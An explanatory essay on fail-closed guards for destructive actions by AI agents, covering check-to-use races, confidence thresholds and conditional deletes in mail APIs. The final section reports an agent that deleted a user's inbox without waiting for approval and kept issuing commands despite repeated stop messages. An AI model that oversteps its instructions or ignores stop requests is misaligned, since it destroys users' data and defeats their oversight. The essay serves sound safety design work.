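# Fail-closed design for destructive actions by AI agents when the system state is uncertain

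## What it means for an agent to fail closed

A fail-closed system allows an action only after a check has approved it. If the check fails, returns an error or never finishes, the system refuses the action. A fail-open system allows the action in those cases. Engineers have long had to choose between the two for locks, valves and railway signals. The same choice now arises for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send mail, run commands and change databases.

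Failing closed matters most for destructive actions, meaning those that remove or overwrite something and are impossible or very hard to undo. An agent that deletes a message because it is an unsent draft relies on the message still being a draft. Such a fact about the system's state is a precondition of the action. The agent usually has some evidence for the precondition, such as a status it read a minute ago or a disk with "staging" in its name, and the evidence is usually right. Fail-closed design concerns cases where the evidence is missing, old or contradictory. In those cases, the agent may decline to act, or a guard may stop it. A guard is code outside the model that blocks the action unless a test of the precondition succeeds.

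### Locks and defaults

An electric door lock that needs current to open stays locked in a power cut, which is called failing closed. A lock that needs current to stay locked releases in a power cut, which is called failing open. A medicine storeroom probably needs a lock that fails closed, while a stairwell in a burning building needs one that fails open. The term "fail-safe" is used for both behaviors. People who fit doors use it for the lock that opens, because the occupants can get out, while in computer security a "fail-safe" default has long meant refusing access.

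The computing usage owes much to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system denies access unless listed conditions are met. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in this kind of mechanism tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They offered all eight principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

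*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the default with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot come in through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency. The door blocks entry but allows escape, so failing closed applies to individual actions rather than to a whole system. When a check is unavailable, an agent can fail closed on deletions and still read files and draft replies.

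Designers often choose to fail open to keep a product running and its support costs low. MITRE's *CWE-636*, the entry for "failing open" in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, traces the weakness to this wish to "fail functional". Anyone who runs an agent has the same incentive. Users will complain the same day if a guard blocks deletions whenever the mail server is slow, but they won't complain about a guard that allows those deletions until something important is gone.

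### A check can give three answers

Suppose a guard looks up a message's status before the agent deletes it. A programmer could write the rule in either of two ways:

- If the status is "draft", delete; otherwise refuse.
- If the status is "sent", refuse; otherwise delete.

These rules agree on every message whose status is "draft" or "sent", so both will pass a test suite that contains only such messages. They differ when the lookup returns "sending", a blank, or a status that the mail provider introduced last week. A check of the precondition "this message has not been sent" can return true, false or unknown, and a program with two branches has to treat "unknown" as either true or false. That choice is nearly all of the design question. The rule that begins with "draft" follows Saltzer and Schroeder's default and refuses to delete the message. The rule that begins with "sent" deletes it,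 though its author may never have chosen that behavior.

"Unknown" also covers two situations that need different responses. In the first, the check runs properly but can't determine the system's state, for example because two copies of a database disagree or a disk has no label showing which environment owns it. This calls for another look, or for a person who can find out. In the second, the check doesn't run because the request timed out, the guard crashed or its password expired. There is then no evidence about the state, and someone has to fix the check.

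A check that did not run is easy to mishandle. Error-handling code often logs the problem and moves on to the next line, which may be the deletion. Worse, a check that nobody connected to the agent cannot block anything. The deletion therefore has to depend on a positive result. For instance, the delete tool can accept only requests that carry the check's approval. If the deletion requires only the absence of an objection, it will go ahead whether the check passed or never ran.

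### What an agent can be unsure of

Before a destructive action, an agent can be wrong about the state of its target, such as whether a message is still a draft or a backup job has finished. It can be wrong about the target's identity or scope, as when a disk belongs to production instead of staging, or a pattern in a command matches three thousand files instead of three. It can be wrong about its authorisation, because the user never approved this deletion or approved a narrower one. It can also be wrong about the outcome of its last action. After a timeout, the request may never have reached the server, or the server may have carried it out and only the reply was lost. This is called an unknown outcome, because the caller sees the same error in both cases.

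A guard that resolves one of these uncertainties does not resolve the others. A check that a record exists and is not in use can pass even when the agent has the wrong record. An up-to-date reading of the target does not show that anyone authorised its deletion, because authorisation comes from a person or a policy. Uncertainty of one kind can also cause an error of another kind, as when doubt about an outcome leads an agent to delete the wrong target. If an agent sends "delete the oldest backup", gets a timeout and tries again, the second request deletes the next-oldest backup if the first one worked.

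### The gap between checking and acting

Even a check that clearly returns "true" can mislead, because the state may change before the agent acts. Say an agent reads the status "draft" at noon, a scheduled send goes out one second later, and the agent's deletion arrives a second after that. The agent has acted on a stale read, meaning a value that was correct when read but has since changed. This is a race condition, because what the deletion removes depends on whether it arrives before or after the send, and nothing controls that order. Security researchers call the pattern "time of check to time of use", and the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts only two papers in this category. Long before AI agents, Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be sceptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier authority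 check.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle banking, travel, messages and files. They reviewed the tool calls by hand and found that in 56 tasks, one call reads something and a later call assumes that it has not changed. The pattern is therefore common in these tasks, though the count does not show how often it leads to errors. In the environment's copy of Slack, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the reading call and the acting call. When they combined the two calls into one tool, so that the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds.

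Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the same gap in agents that operate a web browser, and gave an exact condition for when it does damage. Write s_c for the state of the page at the moment of checking, s_u for its state at the moment of use, and Bind(a, s) for whatever the action a refers to in state s. The agent is exposed when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

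A change on the page is harmless if the agent's action still reaches the target it intended. All ten open-source agents tested failed on at least one kind of change. The changes did not require an attacker. For example, an advertisement that loads late on a news site can move under a click that the agent had aimed at an article.

How an agent specifies its click target made a large difference. Agents that click at screen coordinates hit whatever is now at that spot. Agents that name the page element often avoided this error, because the click usually fails if the element has vanished. But naming the element doesn't check whether the state has changed since the agent decided to act. In one test, a ticket price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy at $600 or less, and the "buy" button stays where it was, so a click on it would still work.

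Jiang and colleagues built a remedy that records changes to the page while the model is planning, checks the record immediately before the action, and aborts if it finds any. This narrows the window from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. They acknowledge that it cannot close the window, because the page keeps changing independently of the agent. Closing it requires the server to check the state and act in a single step, as in a conditional delete, which removes an item only if it is still in the state the caller specifies.

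Stale reads are a particular problem for fail-closed design because the guard receives "true" instead of "unknown" and permits the deletion, as designed. A designer has to put an age limit on readings, so that the guard treats an old "true" as "unknown" and either refuses or checks again.

### When deleting is worth the risk

How sure should an agent be before it deletes? Let p be the probability that its assumption is right, B the benefit of a correct deletion and L the loss from a wrong one. Deleting is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. Refusing is worth nothing and costs nothing. So deleting beats refusing only if

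p > L / (L + B).

If deleting an item to tidy a folder has a benefit of B = 1, and deleting the wrong item has a loss of L = 500, the threshold is 500/501, or about 0.998. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it has the right item should refuse, because on average the deletion would lose about 4 units more than it gained.

The agent may also be able to ask somebody. Let c measure the delay and attention this takes. If the answer is reliable, the agent deletes only if its assumption is right, so asking is worth pB − c. Asking is better than deleting when c < (1 − p)L and better than refusing when c < pB. With c = 0.1, the three options compare as follows.

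| Probability p | Delete | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −49.1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | −4.01 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |

With these values, asking is the best choice for any p between 0.1 and 0.9998. This wide range explains why "ask first" is such a common instruction, but it depends on the person being reliable. If the person carelessly approves one in ten wrong deletions, then at p = 0.9 asking is worth 0.9 − 5 − 0.1 = −4.2, and the agent would do better to refuse. The agent's reading of the system also gets older while it waits for an answer, so a guard should test the precondition again after the approval.

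The threshold also provides a way to judge whether the gap between checking and acting is too long. At 0.998, the agent may be wrong in about two of every thousand deletions. If somebody is going to send a draft at an unpredictable moment in the next ten minutes, the chance that they send it during a 1.70-second gap is 1.70/600, or 2.8 in a thousand. That exceeds the limit even without any other source of error. With a 0.07-second gap, the chance is about 1 in 8,500.

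Designers partly control two of the quantities. A soft delete, which people can reverse for a set period, reduces L. If recovery cuts the loss from 500 to 5, the threshold drops to 0.83 and most refusals become unnecessary. Among deletions that the agent is exactly 99 per cent sure are safe, a policy of refusal makes 99 false refusals (refusals of safe deletions) for every disaster it prevents. At B = 1 and L = 500 the policy is still worthwhile, though the users whose safe deletions are refused may not see it that way. The value of refusing is also not always zero. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, doubts that denying access is a sufficient safe default for cars and planes.

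### Where the probability comes from

The obvious way to estimate p is to ask the model how sure it is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents before, during and after their tasks. Some agents predicted success 77 per cent of the time but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, despite using less information, though the difference was not always significant. Estimates were best calibrated when the researchers told the model to treat the assessment as a search for bugs.

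A model may well be better at judging a single fact about a message or a disk than at judging success at a whole task. But the decision rule is very demanding. If an agent reports 99.9 per cent confidence and is right 95 times in 100, each deletion loses 24 units on average at the values above, even though its reported confidence implies a small gain. A threshold of 0.998 is also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 in 1,000, a tester would need about 1,500 deletions in a row without a mistake.

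A model's confidence score can rest on the same evidence that caused its mistake. If a disk's name leads a model to mistake a production disk for a staging disk, the name also makes the model confident that it is right. Tools do not necessarily correct this. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that agents often trust tool outputs blindly or overrate their abilities just because they have tools.

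Training can make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the eventual result. In a text-based test environment, this made the agent's confidence usable as an early warning of failure, without reducing its success. But the agent learned which tasks it was likely to fail, not which of its attempts at a given task would go wrong, and a guard has to judge the individual attempt before allowing a deletion.

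*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent's decision to act should not depend on the model's confidence. The paper argues that agents should abstain when they lack the inputs, verified state or authorisation that an action requires, and that current practice pushes them to act anyway, a pressure it calls "compliance bias". In AgentBench, a widely used benchmark, the grader for the database tasks compares only the final contents of a table with the correct ones, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that looked it up. The paper notes that other graders give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

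An agent that fails closed pauses when a specific requirement of the operation is not met. For example, a payment tool needs an employee number. If the user says "give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company has two Sarahs, the agent has a "specification gap" and should ask which one. An "authority gap" means that nobody has approved this particular step, so the agent should state what it is about to do and wait. A "verification gap" means that the agent cannot confirm either the current state or the result of an action. It should run one limited check and, if that does not settle the matter, hand over to a person. In each case the agent blocks the next step, names what is missing, leaves a record, and keeps the task open.

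The scheme detects missing and ambiguous information much better than it detects false information. If a request fills in every field but gives a valid number for the wrong disk, there is no specification gap to detect.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested it on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and server administration. In 120 of them, the right response was to stop. The other 24 were safe, and the user had already given approval in the conversation. They compared a plain prompt that told the model to be efficient, a prompt that advised it to be careful, and a guard in code around the tools. For three of the models, the table gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, followed by the share of safe ones that it completed.

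| Model | Plain prompt | Written advice | Guard in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |

Written advice made GPT-4o safer, but the model then completed only one of 24 safe tasks. With the guard, it was safer still and completed more of them. Across all seven models, the guard brought the share of hazards stopped to between 87.5 and 91 per cent.

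The comparison is imperfect because the guard's prompt also included an instruction not to ask again once the user had approved, which the written-advice prompt lacked. That instruction alone could account for some of the recovered usefulness. There are only 24 safe scenarios, so each one moves the score by about four points. The published counts of hazardous scenarios by type add up to 114, not 120. Most important for destructive actions, the guard checks the system's state after the tool call, looking up to five times for evidence that the action took effect. This handles an unknown outcome, such as whether a server restarted, but it can't prevent a deletion based on a stale read, because the item is already gone when the check runs.

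## A sent email deleted after a race with the mail provider

An assistant that looks after someone's mailbox may need to delete stray drafts left behind by mail programs. According to a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, a draft can remain after a message is sent if the program auto-saves it during sending. AI tools also leave stray drafts. Fyxer, a company whose assistant writes draft replies, lists sync delays among the causes of duplicates. So a developer adds a clean-up routine, which is safe as long as nobody has sent the message it is about to delete.

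The case below is hypothetical and does not describe a specific product, but mail providers document most of the behavior it depends on.

### How the clean-up reaches the sent copy

Suppose a user has written a reply to a client and left it in the Drafts folder.

- 10:00:00. The assistant lists the folder and saves the reply's identifier, with the status "draft".
- 10:00:40. The user opens the reply on a phone and sends it. The provider delivers it and files the user's copy under Sent Items.
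- 10:00:42. The assistant refreshes its list, but the answer comes from a copy of the mailbox that does not yet include the send. The reply still appears as a draft.
- 10:01:00. The clean-up deletes everything on the list with the status "draft". The saved identifier now leads to the sent copy, so the provider deletes that.

The assistant then tells the user that it removed one leftover draft. Every call succeeded, so the logs contain no errors to investigate.

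The lag at 10:00:42 is normal for a large mail service. Geene, in *Gmail API Eventual Consistency Explained*, a guide from the email software company Nylas, warns that a send, a label change or a deletion can take a moment to show up in the next read. The accident can happen without the lag, because a list from 10:00:00 is already out of date by 10:00:40. But because of the lag, a second read can also be out of date, so checking again protects less than it seems to.

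### What the user loses

Deleting the sender's copy does not recall the email from the recipient's mail server, so the recipient normally still has it. The sender loses the record of its exact wording, attachments and time of sending. That hardly matters for a lunch invitation, but it may matter a great deal for a notice with a legal deadline.

The missing record can also lead an assistant to write to the client again, because it finds no reply in Sent Items and concludes that the client is still waiting. Drumkit, a service that tracks emails its AI has drafted, acknowledges that in some Outlook setups it may be unable to tell a deleted draft from a sent email, so users can see "Not Sent" beside a message they did send.

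Some evidence suggests that the recipient's copy can be lost as well. *Add support for not saving item in SentItems when sending Draft* (2021), a post on Microsoft's community site, describes a developer's program that sent drafts through Microsoft Graph, the interface that gives other programs access to Outlook mailboxes. The program deleted each message after sending it because customers did not want sent messages to pile up. An immediate deletion could return a "not found" error. After a short wait the deletion appeared to work, but some of the emails never went out, in tests with both Exchange and Gmail recipients. The developer inferred that the service was still using the stored message for delivery when the program deleted it. This is one developer's account and explanation, but it fits with Microsoft's warning that sending may take time and that the copy in Sent Items appears only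 afterwards.

Whether the user can get the sent copy back depends on how the assistant deleted it. *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) explains that when a user empties a message out of Deleted Items in Outlook, it goes to a hidden "Deletions" folder, where the user can still restore it. Permanently deleting a message through Graph moves it to a "Purges" folder, which neither the user's recovery tool nor the administrator's usual recovery command covers. Unless the mailbox is under a legal or similar hold, the next maintenance run removes the message for good.

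A soft delete helps less here than elsewhere because users don't look for a message they believe is in Sent Items. In the earlier example, recovery cut the loss for a wrong deletion from 500 to 5. If users notice only half of the wrong deletions in time to recover the messages, the average loss is 252.5, and the confidence an agent needs before deleting falls only from 0.998 to 0.996.

### A real case from 2013

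This kind of loss has happened without AI. Benny (2013), the developer of the mail program MailMate, warned users about a change in how Gmail handled IMAP, a protocol for reading mail on a server. MailMate uploaded each outgoing message to Drafts while sending it, then copied the sent message to the sent folder and deleted the draft. Gmail began reporting that this deletion had succeeded when it had not, so the draft reappeared. If a user then deleted the duplicate, Gmail also deleted the copy in the sent folder, leaving the message only in the trash.

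A comment on Mozilla's tracker describes related behavior in Gmail, where copying a message to the trash removes it from all folders and Gmail deletes it from the trash after 30 days. The MailMate user therefore had about a month to notice the deletion.

In the reconstruction, the assistant is wrong about the state of the message. The MailMate user was right that a leftover draft was in Drafts, but wrong about the scope of the deletion, which also removed the sent email. A guard that checked only whether the item was a draft would have correctly found that it was and allowed the deletion.

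Benny fixed this in a new version of MailMate by uploading sent messages straight to the sent folder, which left no draft to delete. When a developer controls both the sending and the clean-up, this is probably a better fix than any guard on the deletion.

### Where the race can arise

The reconstruction holds only if the message's old identifier still works after the message is sent. Some mail systems assign a new identifier on sending, and there the assistant's clean-up would not find the message and would delete nothing.

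In Gmail's API, a draft is a container with its own identifier that holds a message. According to Google's *Create and send draft emails*, when the user sends the draft, Gmail deletes it and creates a new message with a new identifier and the label "SENT". A request to delete the old draft should therefore find nothing. But the assistant could still delete the sent email if it learned that the draft doesn't exist, searched for the same subject line and deleted what it found.

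Gmail's draft container also creates a different race. Its identifier stays the same when the user edits the draft, but the identifier of the message inside changes with every edit. If the user rewrites a draft at 10:00:40, the assistant's clean-up at 10:01:00 will delete the new text. Google's *Gmail API . users . drafts*, the reference for one of its code libraries, describes this deletion as immediate and permanent. A careful guard saves both identifiers and refuses to delete the draft if the message's identifier has changed.

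Microsoft Graph offers two kinds of identifier. Microsoft explains that a message's default identifier changes when the message moves to another folder, and a sent draft moves to Sent Items. The old identifier then fails, as in Gmail. Because these changes are inconvenient for programs that store identifiers, Microsoft also offers "immutable" ones, which last as long as the item stays in the same mailbox. Microsoft recommends them for finding sent mail. A program saves the draft's identifier, sends the draft, and uses the same identifier to fetch the copy in Sent Items. A clean-up that kept that identifier could also delete the copy, so choosing the more dependable identifier makes the race in the reconstruction possible in Graph.

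JMAP, a newer open mail protocol, also has stable identifiers. An early draft of its mail specification, *JMAP for Mail*, requires an email to keep its identifier when it changes mailboxes. If a program sends a draft and then moves it to the sent mailbox, the old identifier points to the sent copy, so the race can happen in JMAP too.

IMAP, by contrast, gives each message a number, called a UID, that is unique only within its folder. IMAP does not send mail, so the mail program sends the message through a separate protocol and then stores a copy in the sent folder, where it gets its own UID. On an ordinary server, a command that uses the draft's UID therefore cannot affect the sent copy. Gmail was an exception in 2013 because of how it linked the copies internally.

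With a stable identifier, the assistant can be certain that it has the right message and still be wrong about whether that message is a draft. The ticket-price test by Jiang and colleagues had the same structure.

### Three versions of the guard

The simplest clean-up trusts its saved list.

```
for item in saved_list:
    if item.status == "draft":
        delete(item.id)
```

This code has no guard because it doesn't check the precondition when it deletes the message. A better version reads the message again and deletes it only if it can confirm the precondition.

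```
for item in saved_list:
    try:
        now = fetch(item.id, timeout = 2 seconds)
    on error or timeout:
        refuse(item, "status unknown")
        continue

    if now.is_draft == true
       and now.folder == "Drafts"
       and now.version == item.version:
        delete(item.id)
    else:
        refuse(item, "not a confirmed, unchanged draft")
```

If the provider's reply has no "is_draft" field, the comparison with "true" fails and the guard blocks the deletion. The version check catches a draft that the user has edited since the assistant listed it. In Gmail, the ID of the message inside the draft can serve as the version.

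The guard should check a message's folder as well as its status because providers can return contradictory information. Khanal (2025), in *Sent emails in Outlook show as draft and are empty*, reported that properly sent emails later appeared as blank drafts in Outlook for Mac. It is unclear whether Graph would have returned the same wrong status. In *Problems moving a sent message to another folder*, a developer using Graph waited for each message to reach Sent Items before moving it to another folder, where a blank draft occasionally appeared. A clean-up routine is likely to target blank drafts. If a message has the status "draft" but is outside the Drafts folder, the guard should treat its state as unknown and refuse to delete it.

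An agent fails open if it deletes the draft whenever it finds no sent copy in Sent Items. Because of the delay Microsoft warns about, a message may be on its way before a copy appears there, and the agent would still go ahead with the deletion.

Even if the agent re-reads the message before deleting it, the message's state can change between the reply to "fetch" and the arrival of "delete". A conditional delete removes this gap by having the server check the state as part of the deletion.

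```
for item in saved_list:
    reply = delete_if(item.id,
                      is_draft = true,
                      version = item.version)

    if reply == "deleted":
        log(item)
    else if reply == "condition failed":
        keep(item)
    else:
        report_unknown_outcome(item)
```

If this request times out, the assistant can safely repeat it, because either the item is already gone or the server will test the condition again. Other writes are not always safe to repeat. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Gmail draft*, which documents a Gmail tool for agents, prohibits automatically retrying any uncertain write.

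### What each version costs in lost mail

Suppose a clean-up processes 100,000 drafts, each of which the user sent at a random moment in the previous ten minutes. A status reading that is *a* seconds old is wrong if the user sent the message within those *a* seconds, so the chance of an error is *a*/600. With a 60-second-old list, the chance is 10 per cent, and the clean-up deletes 10,000 sent emails. If the guard rereads each message 0.2 seconds before deleting it, the chance falls to 0.033 per cent, or about 33 emails. With a correct conditional delete, the clean-up deletes no sent emails.

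The provider's lag counts towards the age of a reading. If the server's answer is 5 seconds behind the true state, a re-read 0.2 seconds before the deletion gives data that is 5.2 seconds old when the deletion happens, and the losses rise from 33 to 867. Making the guard's code faster would hardly reduce these losses.

The scenario is deliberately harsh. Most drafts in a real mailbox are abandoned, and deleting them is correct. Let *f* be the share of drafts that the user sends in the ten minutes before the clean-up, *B* the benefit of removing a real leftover and *L* the loss from deleting a sent email. The average value of the clean-up per draft is

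(1 − f)B − f(a/600)L.

It is positive only if

f < B / (B + La/600).

The table uses the earlier values, B = 1 and L = 500. If the share of sent drafts is above the value in the last column, the user would be better off with no clean-up.

| Version | Age of reading | Losses per 100,000 if all drafts were sent | Losses if 1 in 100 was sent | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved list | 60 s | 10,000 | 100 | 2.0% |
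| Re-read, server 5 s behind | 5.2 s | 867 | 8.7 | 18.8% |
| Re-read, no lag | 0.2 s | 33 | 0.3 | 85.7% |
| Correct conditional delete | 0 s | 0 | 0 | None |

By this measure, re-reading the mailbox shortly before deletion is good enough for almost any personal mailbox. Relying on the saved list is a poor choice even for a mailbox with little activity, because it stops being worthwhile once the user sends one draft in fifty shortly before the clean-up. A company that re-reads before deletion but runs clean-ups on millions of mailboxes will still lose records regularly, and each affected customer will see only their own losses.

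A guard that reads the status before asking the user for permission does worse than the saved list. In the harsh scenario, it has a 30 per cent chance of error if the user takes three minutes to answer. OpenWork Labs' *Permanently delete a Gmail draft* requires explicit user confirmation for a deletion that bypasses the trash, so a tool like this needs to read the status after the user confirms.

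These figures exclude cases where the provider reports the wrong status. If the server labelled 1 in 10,000 sent emails as drafts and kept them in the Drafts folder, all the versions would delete about 10 sent emails per 100,000 for that reason alone. The conditional delete wouldn't prevent this, because the server would check the condition against its own incorrect record. An assistant can also wrongly believe an email is unsent without a race, for example when a send succeeds but returns an error and the assistant discards the "unsent" draft.

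Ordinary testing would probably miss the 0.2-second gap. At a loss rate of 1 in 3,000, a tester would need to run about 9,000 clean-ups, all in the harsh scenario, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A much quicker test is to add a pause between the re-read and the deletion, send the draft during the pause, and look in Sent Items.

### Which providers offer a conditional delete

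JMAP comes closest to preventing this race. Its core standard, RFC 8620, gives each type of data in an account a "state string", a short code that changes whenever any item of that type changes. A program can include the last code it saw in a deletion request, using the "ifInState" argument. If the code is out of date, the server aborts the request and returns a "stateMismatch" error. The argument is optional, and without it the server doesn't check the state before deleting.

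The condition covers every email in the account, not just the draft, so even the arrival of a newsletter changes the code. Gondwana (2026), in *JMAP Conditional Set*, points out that this leads to frequent rejections for reasons unrelated to the item in question. If something in a busy mailbox changes every two minutes on average, at random moments, the server would reject about 39 per cent of deletions that use a code from a 60-second-old list. A rejection is a false refusal if the draft itself has not changed, and a developer who sees many of these will be tempted to drop the argument.

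Combining "ifInState" with a re-read solves most of this. The guard fetches the message, confirms that it is a draft, and sends the deletion with the code returned by the fetch. The code is then 0.2 seconds old, so the server rejects about 167 deletions in 100,000, and the guard can repeat the check for those. If the email is sent between the fetch and the deletion, the server rejects the deletion and the email is kept, provided the send immediately changes the email's record on the server.

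Gondwana, who works at the mail company Fastmail, proposes a more precise condition called "ifUnchangedBy". The program lists the values that it expects a particular item to have, and the server deletes the item only if they still match. His example deletes a message only if nobody has read it on another device. JMAP marks drafts with the keyword "$draft", so the equivalent for a clean-up would be:

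```
"ifUnchangedBy": { "M7": { "keywords/$draft": true } },
"destroy":       [ "M7" ]
```

If message M7 no longer has its draft mark, the server keeps it and reports a mismatch. The server handles each message separately, so one sent email does not block the removal of 50 real leftovers. A newsletter arriving has no effect. The proposal is an individual draft from June 2026, not a standard, and it expires in December 2026 unless it is renewed or replaced.

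The draft keyword is itself a possible weakness, because JMAP treats submitting a message and removing the keyword as separate operations, though a program can request both together. Until the keyword is removed, a submitted message still meets the condition "is a draft", and the server will allow its deletion. To close this gap completely, the keyword has to be removed in the same step in which the server accepts the message for delivery. The 2021 report about Graph suggests that real systems can have such a gap, and that if a message is deleted during it, the recipient's copy may be lost too.

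A developer also has to confirm that the server enforces the condition. In *JMAP CalendarEvent/set silently ignores ifInState*, a user of the mail server Stalwart reported that it accepted the `ifInState` argument for calendar changes but never compared it with the current state. The user created an event and sent an update with an outdated code, and the server overwrote the event and reported success. The server did read the argument, because it rejected a number in place of a text string. The same test on email produced the correct error. After reading the source code, the user suspected that contacts, files and several other types had the same fault, but had reproduced it only for calendar events. The project has since fixed the calendar fault.

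An ignored condition is a particularly bad way to fail open, because the developer has written the guard correctly and the reply looks like a normal success. A good way to test for this is the Stalwart user's method of sending a condition that should fail and checking that the server refuses.

IMAP has a partial equivalent in RFC 7162, an extension that gives every message a number that rises when its flags change. A program can tell the server to change a flag only if that number is no higher than a given value, using the "UNCHANGEDSINCE" condition. IMAP deletes a message in two steps, flagging it as deleted and then expunging it, and the condition applies only to the flagging. A plain expunge removes every message in the folder that is flagged as deleted, including any flagged by another program, so a clean-up should name the messages to expunge.

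Gmail's API appears to offer no way to delete a draft only if it is in an expected state. The deletion method in the Google library takes only the user, the draft's identifier and a formatting option. The identifier expires when the draft is sent, which gives much of the same protection for sent mail. It doesn't protect drafts that have been edited, and the best available check for those is to re-read the draft before deleting it.

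Microsoft describes Graph's delete call as deleting a message in the user's mailbox, which includes sent and received mail as well as drafts. By contrast, according to Microsoft's reference for updating messages, a program can change the subject or recipients only if the message's "isDraft" property is true. A developer should test the delete call with a stale condition before assuming that it honors conditions.

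### A drafts-only guard in use

Outlook Assistant, an open-source tool that connects AI agents to Outlook through Graph, applies a similar rule to deletions. Little Bear Apps' *How to Create and Manage Email Drafts* calls it the "drafts-only guard". The tool's commands for updating, sending and deleting drafts reject any identifier that does not belong to an unsent draft. The guard is always on, whereas rate limits and the list of permitted recipients depend on settings. The check runs in the tool's code and does not depend on whether the model has classified the message correctly. A deleted draft skips the Deleted Items folder, but the user can restore it for a limited time with Outlook's recovery feature.

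The help page also says that a draft's identifier becomes invalid after sending. That is true of Graph's default identifiers, and with those the guard is mostly a backup. But Little Bear Apps also offers optional immutable identifiers, for more reliable work across several tools. These stay valid after sending, so for users who turn them on, the guard is the main protection against deleting the sent copy because of a stale list.

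Other parts of the tool handle uncertainty similarly. An agent can ask for a "dry run", a preview that changes nothing, when it creates a draft. The tool does not support dry runs of deletions, so it refuses those requests. Many programs ignore options they don't recognise, which here would turn a preview into a real deletion. Requests that time out count against the limit on new replies, because they may have left a draft behind. When the user has set a list of permitted recipients, the tool checks the draft's current recipients against it before sending, so it catches an address that somebody added later in Outlook.

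Little Bear Apps' *How to Use Outlook Assistant in AI Agents* adds written instructions for the agent to confirm with the user before deleting anything, and to treat policy refusals as final and not look for a way around them. An agent that responded to "Draft not found" by searching for a message with the same subject would violate the spirit of the second instruction, although it does not mention this case. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found in experiments that written instructions of this kind are weaker than a guard in code.

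Little Bear Apps does not explain whether the tool reads the status and then sends a separate deletion, or how long the interval between them is. Its description of the guard also does not cover a status lookup that times out. If the tool makes two calls to Graph 0.2 seconds apart, the harsh scenario gives 33 lost emails per 100,000 with immutable identifiers, and more if the status Graph returns is out of date. The tool's developer could shorten the interval but could not remove it from outside the server. Microsoft could remove it by applying its "isDraft" rule to deletions, as it already does to subject changes.

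## An inbox deleted after the agent lost its instruction to ask first

The assistant in the last section had permission to delete drafts but was wrong about which messages were drafts. An agent can also identify every message correctly but delete some without permission. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described such a case on X in February 2026. She had told an AI agent to suggest deletions and wait for her answer, but it began deleting without waiting.

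The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and computer. Her copy ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone.

### From the toy inbox to the real one

Yue had used the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, and it had worked well. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email from other accounts when she gave it her real inbox too. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

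Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted Yue's posts on his blog, also described her screenshots. In one command, the agent wrote of a "nuclear option" to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a keep list. In another, it wrote that it would keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent continued issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini, and later told the agent, in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

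In the posts that Willison quotes, Yue doesn't say how many emails she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at "hundreds", and *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts it at over 200. A widely copied version, which gives 2,847 emails and a different instruction, does not match her posts. The visible command moved mail to the trash, so she could probably have recovered much of it.

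### How an instruction drops out of a conversation

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The user's instructions and every email the agent reads have to fit in it. When a long session nears the limit, the software around the model replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called context compaction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that the program keeps the full conversation on disk, but the model receives only the summary and the full text of recent messages. If the summary omits an instruction, the model works without it, even though the instruction is still in the saved transcript.

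Yue said that her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This would also explain why the problem didn't appear with the toy inbox. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), an email takes 500, and compaction starts when the window is three-quarters full, which is OpenClaw's current rule for a window of that size. The first compaction then comes after about 300 emails. A test with 50 emails will never reach it, however often the user repeats the test in a new session. A more useful test would force a compaction halfway through, which OpenClaw users can do by typing "/compact", and check whether the agent still waits.

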